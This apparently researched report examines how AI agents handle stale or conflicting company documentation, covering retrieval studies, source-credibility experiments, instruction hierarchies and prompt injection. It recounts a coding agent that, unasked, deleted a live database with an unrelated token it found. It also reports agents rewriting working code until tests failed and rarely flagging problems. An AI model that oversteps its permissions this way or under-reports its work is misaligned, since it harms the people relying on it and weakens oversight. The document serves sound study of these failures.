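The numbers made the order clear, so missing information can't explain these errors. The models may have already favoured the older statement. The experiment used invented updates to real facts. One update named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, replacing Pierre Beaumarchais, who actually wrote it. The test therefore can't separate a failure to reject outdated statements from a preference for familiar facts over false ones. Models can also favour the older statement when the change is real, because they learn old facts in training. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes open models that can produce a newer fact when the prompt points to the right time, but otherwise prefer the older one. This preference might make a model more likely to believe a runbook for an old version of a popular database, but it wouldn't favour an outdated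 private server name that the model never saw in training.

Another explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the different parts of its input as it produces each word. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a user's preferences kept changing. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old preference, the researchers could usually still read the current one from the model's internal numbers, and a simple classifier gave it an average probability of about 85%. The model's attention was weighted towards the old values, more strongly when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most such errors when the question asked for that value directly.

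Guo and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why repetition makes this worse. Suppose the input contains one current value with attention score $s_c$ and $k$ old values with scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$. If the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention, then

$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_k}}$$

When all the scores are equal, this is $1/(k+1)$. With four old values, the current one has a 20% chance, even though no old value scores higher. Real models have many layers and can do much better. Still, the formula suggests a reason to worry about wikis where one new page competes with several old ones that all mention orders-db-1.

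Ouyang and colleagues gave models both passages and asked them to judge whether each of the two answers was the most current one. Llama-70B then gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time when it had judged both answers correctly, compared with 73% when it had misjudged both. Recognising old information seems to help more here than it did for Ahmed and colleagues' Llama-8B, which was told to follow the document. Easy questions could also explain part of the gap between the two error rates, because the model would be likely to both judge and answer them correctly.

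### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and the result depends on whether the model sees one document or can compare two versions.

Oh and colleagues repeated their swap of collection dates with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the strongest public models in October 2026. Across 128 Wikipedia pages, the swap lowered their accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, compared with 38 to 53 for the open models on the same pages. Reasoning before answering may partly explain the smaller loss. Turning on Qwen3.5-35B's thinking mode cut its loss from 30 points to 11. But reasoning doesn't always prevent a large loss, since Nemotron-3-Nano, another reasoning model, still lost 52 points.

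Language models still tend to believe a single document when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as a wrong name before a question about who directed a film. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer about 98% of the time. The rate fell to between 6% and 12% when the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to use their own knowledge. With the same prompt, the open models in the study, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still adopted the false answer 51% and 71% of the time.

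So for the commercial models at least, deferring to a document looks more like a default that a prompt can change than an inability to resist. Changing that default is useful for questions about medicine or law, but it helps a company much less, because a model that knows nothing about the retailer's servers has no knowledge of its own to use instead.

Other recent models often defer to a document too. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models in November 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose health, psychology and economics questions that all five models reliably answered correctly, then had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question. In multiple-choice tests, the models mostly adopted the document's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted more than the others.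 Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks with the same kind of document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. This suggests that models may often fail to flag outdated pages, which tend to be plausible because they used to be true. However, both this study and Jeripity Venkata's used false claims rather than outdated ones. A model may have seen an outdated claim many times in training, often in reliable sources, and could be even less likely to reject it.

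Even strong models can still fail to work out the current state from a long history of changes. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse and software-release operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the researchers gave them the final state directly. Few wiki pages are as demanding as these logs, but models face a mild version of the same task when employees keep adding corrections at the bottom of a page without deleting anything.

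None of these experiments used a company's wiki, and models might do better or worse on a real one. Ahmed and colleagues' documents were single sentences. A real runbook is longer and may contain clues to its age, such as a dead link or the name of a team that no longer exists, and a capable model might notice them. It also contains many correct details, which could make the outdated ones more convincing. The test of validity periods offered only two answers, with no option to say that the guidance might have changed. Multiple choice can also understate how often a model gives outdated answers. On one set of questions about changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without a list of options, but old values made up 82% of its errors in free text, compared with 29% in multiple choice.

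Some measures can improve results without a better model. Ahmed and colleagues reduced P modestly by re-ranking search results to favour recent documents, though this depended on the dates being right. A company can also test its own system by asking a question that a page it knows to be superseded answers wrongly, with the replacement page left out of the search results. Unlike the public benchmarks, this would measure how the model performs when it has only the company's documents to rely on.

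## Can an agent tell which of two conflicting pages is the official one?

Suppose the retailer's agent searches for a way to restore the orders database and finds the old runbook, the recovery page that replaced it, and a chat message from last Tuesday in which an engineer suggests skipping a step of the new procedure to save time. All three are relevant to the task. The recovery page and the chat message are also current, since both describe the system as it is now. Only the recovery page has authority, because the team responsible for the database agreed on it, whereas the message is one engineer's idea.

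A similarity search measures only how relevant a page is to the query. For *LayerRAG-Bench*, Shams (2026) created 80 company policies, each with a current and a superseded document, and asked three questions about each policy. A search that used each document's status and year ranked the right one first for 90% of the questions. Without that information, the figure fell to 48%, about the same as choosing at random between the two versions. Shams's search matched words rather than embeddings, but the formula for an embedding search also leaves out status and year.

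An agent that prefers the newest text would rule out the old runbook, but it might also choose the engineer's message over the official page. Xu built this trap into a set of test questions. For some company policies, the collection includes a Slack message, at most ten days old, that gives a wrong value.

Sometimes no single page is the official one. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction project in which documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 amend, one after another, the required grade of concrete. The permanent station box now needs Grade 40, but retaining walls that aren't attached to it may remain at Grade 30. A reader has to trace deletions and replacements through all three documents to find this out.

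### What employees look at

Employees who find two conflicting pages can usually check information other than the text. An agent that receives only passages from those pages doesn't get most of that information.

| Cue | Where an employee finds it | What is left in a retrieved passage |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Page header or edit history | Nothing, unless the software adds the name |
| Space, such as "Operations" or "Personal notes" | Navigation menu or web address | Nothing, unless the software adds the path |
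| Approval status | Label near the title | At most a few words in the first passage |
| "Deprecated" banner | Top of the page | At most a few words in the first passage |
| Colleagues' opinions | Chat, meetings, comments | Nothing, or a separate passage with no link to the page |

Splitting a page into passages can separate a banner even from a command close to it. Suppose someone typed "Deprecated" at the top of a runbook whose restore command starts at word 500. If passages are 600 words long and overlap by 300, passage 1 covers words 1 to 600 and includes both the banner and the command. Passage 2 covers words 301 to 900 and includes only the command. Passage 2 may also be the better match for a question about restoring the database, because it consists mostly of restore steps, while passage 1 opens with an introduction and a list of contacts. If the search returns only passage 2, the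 agent has no sign that the runbook is deprecated. Developers overlap passages to keep sentences in context, but here the overlap creates a second copy of the command without the warning. With these settings, only commands in the first 300 words are certain to be returned with the banner.

An agent that can open whole pages may do better. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI models read the records of invented companies and build customer support agents from them. One company, an airline, had more than 10,000 documents and chats, including outdated drafts. Some support agents used read-only shell commands to list, search and open these files. They resolved about 9 to 10 percentage points more tickets than agents that searched an index of the same material. Devanathan and colleagues point out that the index returned passages without headings or signs of authority,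 whereas an agent using the shell can check a file for words such as "draft" or "archived". This explanation is plausible, but the shell also let agents read longer passages and search again, and the experiment doesn't separate these advantages.

In a smaller test with a few dozen documents, Devanathan and colleagues added dated drafts and archived pages that contradicted the rules in force. Accuracy stayed about the same, because the models that built the agents read every file and mostly discarded the old ones. However, the contradictory pages all carried visible markers, and the researchers warn that real companies often have unmarked contradictions.

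Even a clear marker may not stop an agent from using outdated information when there is no current page to use instead. In another version of the test, the researchers deleted the clause that named the team responsible for audit log exports. The support agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. The agents from six of the seven builder models failed every one of these tickets, sending the requests to a team named only in a retired note that was marked as no longer applicable.

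Old versions also seem to do more harm as they accumulate. The airline's agents resolved about seven in ten tickets when they had every rule they needed, but only about one in three when they also had six or more stale versions. Part of that drop may have come from those tickets being harder for other reasons.

The official page may also be hard to find among everything else a company writes. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) contains about 500,000 documents generated for an invented software company, in proportions meant to be realistic, with 275,000 from Slack and 5,000 from Confluence. On 20 questions where documents disagreed, GPT-5.4 answered 18 correctly with keyword search, 16 with an agent that used shell commands and 12 with embedding search. The embedding search found only 55% of the documents needed for these questions, so the model probably never saw the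 right page for many of the questions it got wrong. Keyword search did at least as well as the shell here, unlike the index in Devanathan and colleagues' experiment, although a difference of two questions means little.

A model can choose the right answer without noticing that the pages disagree. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, has 983 expert-checked examples, and models recognised conflicting information in it less than 45% of the time. If an answer doesn't mention the conflict, the employee who gets it has no reason to look for the other page.

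### Which sources do models prefer?

A company could add the missing cues back to each passage, but this only helps if models use them sensibly. Early evidence was discouraging. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding a line saying that a passage was about the question made the models considerably more likely to choose its answer. Adding scientific references had little effect or made this less likely. The models apparently treated relevance as evidence that a passage was correct. However, the passages didn't include the web address, date or headings, so the models had little information for judging the publisher.

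Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested source labels directly. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or product that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts. Their measure is the change in the probability of an answer when the labels appear:

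$$SP = P(\text{answer A} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{answer A} \mid \text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without labels and 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media account supports B, SP is 0.15. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one without. These preferences would often help an agent reading a wiki, where a page from the database team usually deserves more weight than a personal note.

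Repetition overcame this preference, though. When Schuster and colleagues included the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. Preferences shifted by an average of 30 percentage points, although no new source supported the claim. Repeating the text had a much larger effect than adding a second source. When the researchers credited the claim to two users but printed the table only once, the shift was 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table.

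Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility removed 78% of the effect when government and social media sources conflicted. The tests were multiple-choice, without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models that reason first may be less susceptible.

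Wikis contain a lot of repetition because employees copy commands from one page to another, and overlapping passages add more. A search can return the old restore command twice from a single runbook. If the new page contributes only one passage, the old command has the same advantage that the social media user had.

Models also prefer some real sources to others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by changing the source on otherwise equivalent content. When recommending papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health research but 19% of the time for computer vision, which is a reasonable use of its reputation. But the preference depended on recognising the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, and in 53% when it saw the account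 name @apfactcheck. Telling models to ignore their source preferences mostly failed.

No public model has learned which of the retailer's wiki spaces are considered reliable. A model can only infer this from the spaces' names, and the team may have abandoned a space called "Official database procedures" two years ago.

### When a written rule contradicts the system

An agent can sometimes check whether a page is current by comparing it with the system it describes, rather than with another page. Two experiments with coding agents suggest that agents often trust the page over the system.

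In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a project with working code and a written standard of ten rules. One rule covered whether to calculate money in whole cents or in floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In 39 trials where the standard and the code disagreed, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision.

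The researchers then compared three conditions, with ten trials in each and 3,385 decisions in total. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with good existing code, and in 33% when they had the good code but no standard. When the standard required the worse practice, they chose the better one in 0% of decisions, even though the existing code still used it. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that it is better to delete an outdated standard than to leave it in place. The 33% result also shows that agents were poor at picking up conventions from code, even when nothing contradicted it.

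Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md specified one convention while the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify a print command for progress messages when all the code used a logging system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. The projects included each kind of conflict in both directions, so a model's default coding style couldn't explain the result.

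The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. In one reply it wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

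Claude Code's behaviour resembles a pattern that *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes, in which a coding agent acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. Mentioning the conflict in the final reply is useful in a software project, because a reviewer can still reject the change, but it is too late if a restore command has already overwritten live orders.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, an instruction to follow the existing code wherever the documentation conflicted with it and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

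Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool, and developers train models to rank tool output below instructions. The success of the added sentence fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that models favour explicit rules over patterns they have to infer. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, the standard was an ordinary project file, which the agents presumably opened with the same tool as the code, yet they followed the standard over the code every time. However, the tasks told the agents to reread the standard, which may have given it the user's authority. Neither experiment delivered the same text through both channels, which would help to separate these explanations.

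The agents' choice was also more reasonable than the percentages suggest. A file that disagrees with the code may be out of date, or the team may have adopted a new convention and not yet changed the code. Xu and Wu tested only the case where the file was wrong. If the file were right, their sentence would keep agents on the old convention.

Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions that an agent can check, such as "We use print for progress messages". The distinction also applies to wikis. The server name in the old runbook is a description, so an agent can check it against the list of running servers. An approval limit for invoices is a rule, and an agent can't confirm it from last month's approvals, which would show what employees did rather than what the finance department allows.

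Outdated lines from real projects had less consistent effects. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents used an obsolete test command in 78 of 80 runs but never went to an obsolete code location, because their tasks didn't require it.

### Does a runbook count as an instruction?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, and instructions with more authority override those with less. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version, which ranked the platform above developers, developers above users, and users above tools. By default, models had to treat instructions in attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions". Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists three "principals" that the model should help: Anthropic, the operators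 who build on its models, and end users. A wiki page is none of these. Ranking retrieved text low helps protect agents against prompt injection, because they can read a planted command without obeying it.

A runbook is a harder case, because an engineer who asks an agent to recover the orders database from the runbook wants it to run the commands on that page. An agent that refused every command in retrieved text could not do this job. One workable reading is that the engineer sets the goal and the page describes how to reach it. The agent may then run the restore command, but it should ignore a line on the same page that tells it to email the customer list to a supplier. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* allows for something similar, since it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects.

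The stale command passes this test because restoring a backup onto orders-db-1 is the kind of step the engineer had in mind. A rule that filters out unwanted goals won't catch an outdated method.

These rules also don't settle which of two pages to follow. They rank developers, users and tools, but the old runbook and its replacement both arrive as tool output and so have the same rank. The company could rank its own documents in the agent's instructions, for example by telling the agent to follow the Operations space when pages disagree and to report the disagreement. Xu and Wu's result suggests that agents would often comply, although their experiment didn't involve wiki pages. The instruction would also work only if each passage included the name of its space.

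How a developer connects a runbook to an agent can change the runbook's rank without anyone reviewing its content. If the developer pastes the old runbook into the agent's standing instructions, it ranks as an instruction, while the list of running servers still arrives as tool output. The agent might then trust the runbook over a list that no longer includes orders-db-1, much as the coding agents trusted their instruction files over the code.

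## What do agents do when an outdated instruction tells them to act?

An outdated instruction sometimes fails as soon as an agent tries it, so the agent can notice the problem. The agents that Xu and Wu tested rarely had that chance, because code written to an abandoned convention usually still runs. In November 2026, Mehtiyev and colleagues studied instructions that pointed to files and folders that no longer existed, so the mismatch was visible in the project itself.

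### Three lines that had gone out of date

The researchers searched GitHub for instruction files that still named a path after developers had moved what was there. They picked three lines from active projects:

- The file for pyflow, which analyses Python programs, gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running one group of tests. Developers moved those tests to another folder in July 2026.
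- The file for cog, which packages machine-learning models, says where to find the code for a particular interface. That code is now in a different file.
- The file for aghub, a project in the Rust language, lists the steps for adding a component and puts the new code in a folder that has since moved.

All three lines were correct when the maintainers wrote them. The maintainers had edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times since the moves without fixing the lines.

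The researchers prepared 22 bugs, most of them small ones they had planted themselves. The agent received only a bug report, and Claude Code loaded the instruction file automatically. The researchers tested three versions of this file, with the outdated line left unchanged, corrected to the current path, or removed, and kept the code and the bug the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each worked on every bug five or seven times with each version, for a total of 732 runs.

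### A test run that tested nothing

In one pyflow task, the researchers had reversed a condition in the code, which made one test fail. Sonnet searched for the faulty code, read it and corrected it in three tool calls. It did this with every version of the instruction file, and the runs differed only in how Sonnet then checked its fix.

When the outdated line was present, Sonnet ran the documented command. The folder no longer existed, so the testing program found nothing to run and exited with an error. However, Sonnet had passed the output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines of a text. The shell normally reports whether the last command in such a chain succeeded. Because `tail` succeeded, the call counted as a success, although its output showed that no tests had run. Sonnet needed two more attempts to check the fix properly.

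That run took six calls, compared with four when the line was correct and five when it was missing. All three runs fixed the bug, so the difference would not have been visible from the result alone.

Of the 80 runs with the outdated command, 64 included at least one call that ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. In 16 of the 38 runs where Haiku used the command, it also discarded the error messages, which made the problem harder to see. Sonnet's output always included the message that the folder was missing, which was its only sign that something had gone wrong.

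### What made agents use the old path

The table shows how many runs used the old path, for both models together.

| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The main difference was whether the task led the agent to what the line described. Every pyflow task ended with running tests, so nearly every agent used the command. None of the cog bugs required the file that had moved, so the zero result for cog doesn't show that outdated locations are harmless. An agent fixing a different bug might have gone straight to the old location.

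The aghub results depended on how specific the bug report was. When it described only the general area of the problem, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and gave its current location, Haiku still went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet did so in 12 of 20, starting from the instruction file instead of the location in the report.

Agents mentioned the instruction file before using the old path in only 2 of 133 runs. Without that mention, an engineer reading the record of a run would see the agent look in the wrong folder but would have to guess why.

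Outdated instructions caused little extra work where the researchers could measure it. On the pyflow tasks, Sonnet typically used 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, about a third more. This difference is no longer statistically clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show an effect, and its typical number of calls was lower with the outdated command. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that outdated lines change what agents do than that they waste a particular amount of work.

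### Agents recovered but left the page as it was

Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the current tests or folder, usually by searching the project. The median recovery took two calls. This is a good result for an engineer who only wants the bug fixed.

Only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the outdated path, and none suggested correcting it, so whoever maintains the instructions would rarely learn of the problem from them. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Whether Sonnet mentioned the problem seemed to depend on when it came up. With bug reports that named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the outdated test command while checking its fix, and it told the user in 17 of 20 runs. With vaguer bug reports, it ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it.

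The agents' restraint was reasonable, since the task was to fix a bug. In 22 of its 120 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file in its final report, often adding that it had left them alone because they were unrelated. A company might well prefer this to an agent that rewrites documentation without being asked. But the outdated line stays in the file, so the next agent reads it too. If each session makes two extra calls, 200 sessions a week would waste 400 calls that a one-line edit could prevent.

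Deleting the line helped less than correcting it, because agents still needed the information. Without a documented test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and used 7.8 calls, as many as with the wrong command. On aghub, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 runs, although it no longer appeared in any file. Only the corrected line stopped every agent from using the old path.

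This is compatible with Mohammadi and colleagues' advice to delete an outdated standard, because their wrong standard led to worse code, whereas the wrong test command only made Sonnet do extra work. Deleting a dangerous instruction would still be a large improvement. If the retailer deleted its old runbook, the agent would have to find the new recovery page or work out a restore procedure, and working one out has its own risks.

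### When the old command still works

Mehtiyev and colleagues chose only lines whose old path had stopped working, and the agents' high recovery rate depends on that choice. Agents got an error when they tried the old path, and the current tests or code were still there to find. A failed attempt changed nothing, so an agent could try again.

The retailer's restore command meets these conditions only if orders-db-1 no longer exists. An agent like Sonnet would then probably search for the current database. If the old name now points to the live machine, the command overwrites today's orders and reports success. An agent that checks its work might not notice the error, because the database still responds and is full of orders.

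Nothing in that sequence prompts the agent to look for a newer page, so being good at searching wouldn't help, and finding the page afterwards wouldn't bring back the orders. This is an inference from how the experiment worked, since Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test a command that still runs but does the wrong thing. Their results do give some reason to worry about such commands, because many of their agents' checks looked successful even when the command had failed completely.

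A bank or a purchasing department may have more of these silent errors than a software team, because a computer system often has no way to reject an outdated rule. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks in which outdated guidance stays accessible, gives a simple example. An account holds 60 dollars and must never fall below 20, but an agent pays a 60-dollar bill from it and the payment goes through without an error. An invoice that an agent approves under an old limit would also go through.

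*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a real case in which a lender used agents to check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. Its compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an additional check. The new document reached the system automatically, but an employee still had to approve it before the agent could use it. In the meantime, the agent retrieved the old policy and kept putting these applicants through the additional check.

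Internal auditors found the problem, which neither the agent nor its monitoring software had noticed. Each check worked as intended, so an error log would have recorded nothing. The approval step was meant to keep bad documents out, but it left an outdated one in use while its replacement awaited approval. Applicants were only inconvenienced, although Guda and colleagues note that this could still raise a legal concern about unfair treatment. If the compliance team had added a check instead of removing one, the same delay would have let applicants through without that check.

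*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested more dangerous instructions. It gave nine models a revoked policy that permitted a risky action, alongside a current policy that prohibited it. The four scenarios included a destructive use of the shell and the theft of a secret. In one version, a filter blocked shell commands that it classed as dangerous. The agents didn't get around any of these blocks, but the filter stepped in during only 9 of 360 runs and made little difference, because the revoked policy permitted actions that the filter did not class as dangerous. These agents were shown the current prohibition, which an agent that retrieves only the old runbook would not see.

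Software that looks for outdated instructions has a similar weakness. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a program that reads procedures written for agents and checks the web addresses, software versions and settings they rely on. It can compare a version number with a public registry, but it may miss a change in how a service behaves if the address stays the same.

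### Correct documentation can mislead too

Up-to-date documentation can also mislead an agent without causing an error. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for accounts and stock. The agents worked by typing commands. In one comparison, some agents could also read the platform's official documentation and were told to consult it first. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

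| Platform | Sonnet 4.6 without documentation | Sonnet 4.6 with it | Opus 4.6 without documentation | Opus 4.6 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 73.6% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| GitLab | 76.5% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| ERPNext | 67.6% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

Documentation made almost no difference overall. For Sonnet, it seemed to hurt on ServiceNow and help on ERPNext. Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, attribute this to how the companies write their documentation. ServiceNow's pages are mostly for people using the website, and the technical ones list every operation without indicating which to use for a common job. ERPNext's pages explain one task at a time. Training may also have already covered ServiceNow and GitLab well, so that a manual adds less.

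Little data supports either explanation. The researchers ran each version of this comparison once, and a gain of 4.7 percentage points on ERPNext's 207 tasks could easily be chance. The drop on ServiceNow is harder to attribute to chance, but it did not appear with Opus, the stronger model.

Two individual tasks are more informative. In the first, Sonnet had to order a laptop on ServiceNow with certain software options. Without documentation, it needed seven tool calls. It twice got an error because of misplaced quotation marks, fixed the problem and placed the order with a single operation. With documentation, it spent 12 of its 19 calls finding and reading pages, then followed their instructions to add the laptop to a cart and check out. ServiceNow accepted the order and returned a valid request number, but the software options were missing.

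The documentation was accurate, but it left out the simpler operation and didn't clearly explain that the options needed a separate step. Sonnet recovered from the visible errors but never noticed the hidden one. This fits the wider data, in which Sonnet's successful and failed ServiceNow tasks had similar rates of error messages. Visible errors apparently didn't determine whether a task succeeded.

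In the second task, documentation helped. Sonnet had to set up a customer on ERPNext so that staff could issue invoices without a sales order. This requires turning on a setting called `so_required`, although the name suggests it should be off. Without documentation, Sonnet left it off, got no error and failed the task. With documentation, it learned that such an exception existed, looked up the setting's full description and turned it on. A company that told its agents to ignore written guidance would therefore avoid some silent errors but introduce others.

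### When a company changes its rules

The experiments so far mostly test one instruction at a time. In Context2Agent Bench, Devanathan and colleagues instead changed their invented airline's rules in several rounds of three to nine changes each. After every round, an AI model had to update the customer support agent it had built from the airline's documents. The researchers then tested the agent on tickets about new, changed and unchanged rules.

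Some support agents worked from the airline's original documents. Others worked from rules that the builder had rewritten into notes, a network of linked facts, or the agents' own prompts. The table gives the share of tickets each design resolved.

| What the support agent worked from | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, read with shell commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
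| Rules written into the prompts | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, read with shell commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, searched through an index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, searched through an index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Agents working from the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones, about twice the drop with the other designs. Devanathan and colleagues explain that the original documents keep the old rule next to the new one, while a builder that rewrites its notes replaces the old rule.

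Comparing changed rules with new ones probably overstates the effect, because most designs also did worse on unchanged rules than on new ones. Both designs that used original documents scored 7 points lower on changed rules than on unchanged ones, while the other designs ranged from 5 points lower to 2 points higher. Rewriting still did better, but by a smaller margin. Each combination of builder and design ran only once, and the tickets about changed rules may have been harder for other reasons.

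Old versions of a rule in the files did not always cause mistakes. On one ticket about a hotel refund, support agents with three or four old versions of the rule in their files still gave the right answer in all 14 attempts. Rewriting also does not help if the builder misses the change. For another invented company, the first update added dozens of pages and edited existing ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as the builder, filtered the documents by modification date, overlooked the new pages and produced a much worse support agent.

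In the same experiments, agents handled corrections poorly when they had already acted. Some simulated customers gave a wrong booking, date or amount and corrected it in their next message. Support agents resolved 66% of tickets from straightforward customers, but less than half that share of tickets from customers who corrected themselves. The agents had often issued a payout or disabled an access key after the first message, and they didn't reverse it when the correction came. The two groups had different tickets, so the customers' behaviour may not explain the whole gap. These customers corrected their mistakes right away, but an agent that has restored the wrong backup might not learn of the error until somebody notices that today's orders are missing.

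## When does an agent use a credential it happens to find?

Agents that run into an error usually look for another way to finish the task. This worked well for Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents when a folder had moved, because searching the project did no harm. But when a login is refused, an agent that keeps looking may find a token that somebody left in a file, a chat or a wiki page.

### The deletion at PocketOS

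PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted everything else, including deleting storage. The deletion took nine seconds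 and erased the live database, which was on that volume, along with its backups.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a live volume with it. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about who was to blame for the token's wide permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not which operations it permits. If the domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest token that could manage them might have been able to delete the live database.

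PocketOS got its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Railway keeps a separate set of backups for disasters. Crane's post predates the recovery, as do some retellings, including heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which describes PocketOS as running on a three-month-old backup. The deletion therefore caused a weekend of disruption rather than a permanent loss. During that weekend, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

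Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its own rules. This reply, which news reports called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the record in front of it, much as an outsider would. The main rule it quoted was also narrower than the reply suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, but the agent had deleted storage at a cloud provider.

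The token was in a file, not a wiki, and nothing in either account suggests that outdated documentation played a part. The token may not strictly have been forgotten, because PocketOS might still have needed it for its domains. But the company had lost track of how much the token permitted, or never knew. The same could easily happen with the administrator token that an engineer pasted into the retailer's old runbook for a single restore command.

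### Borrowed tokens at Anthropic

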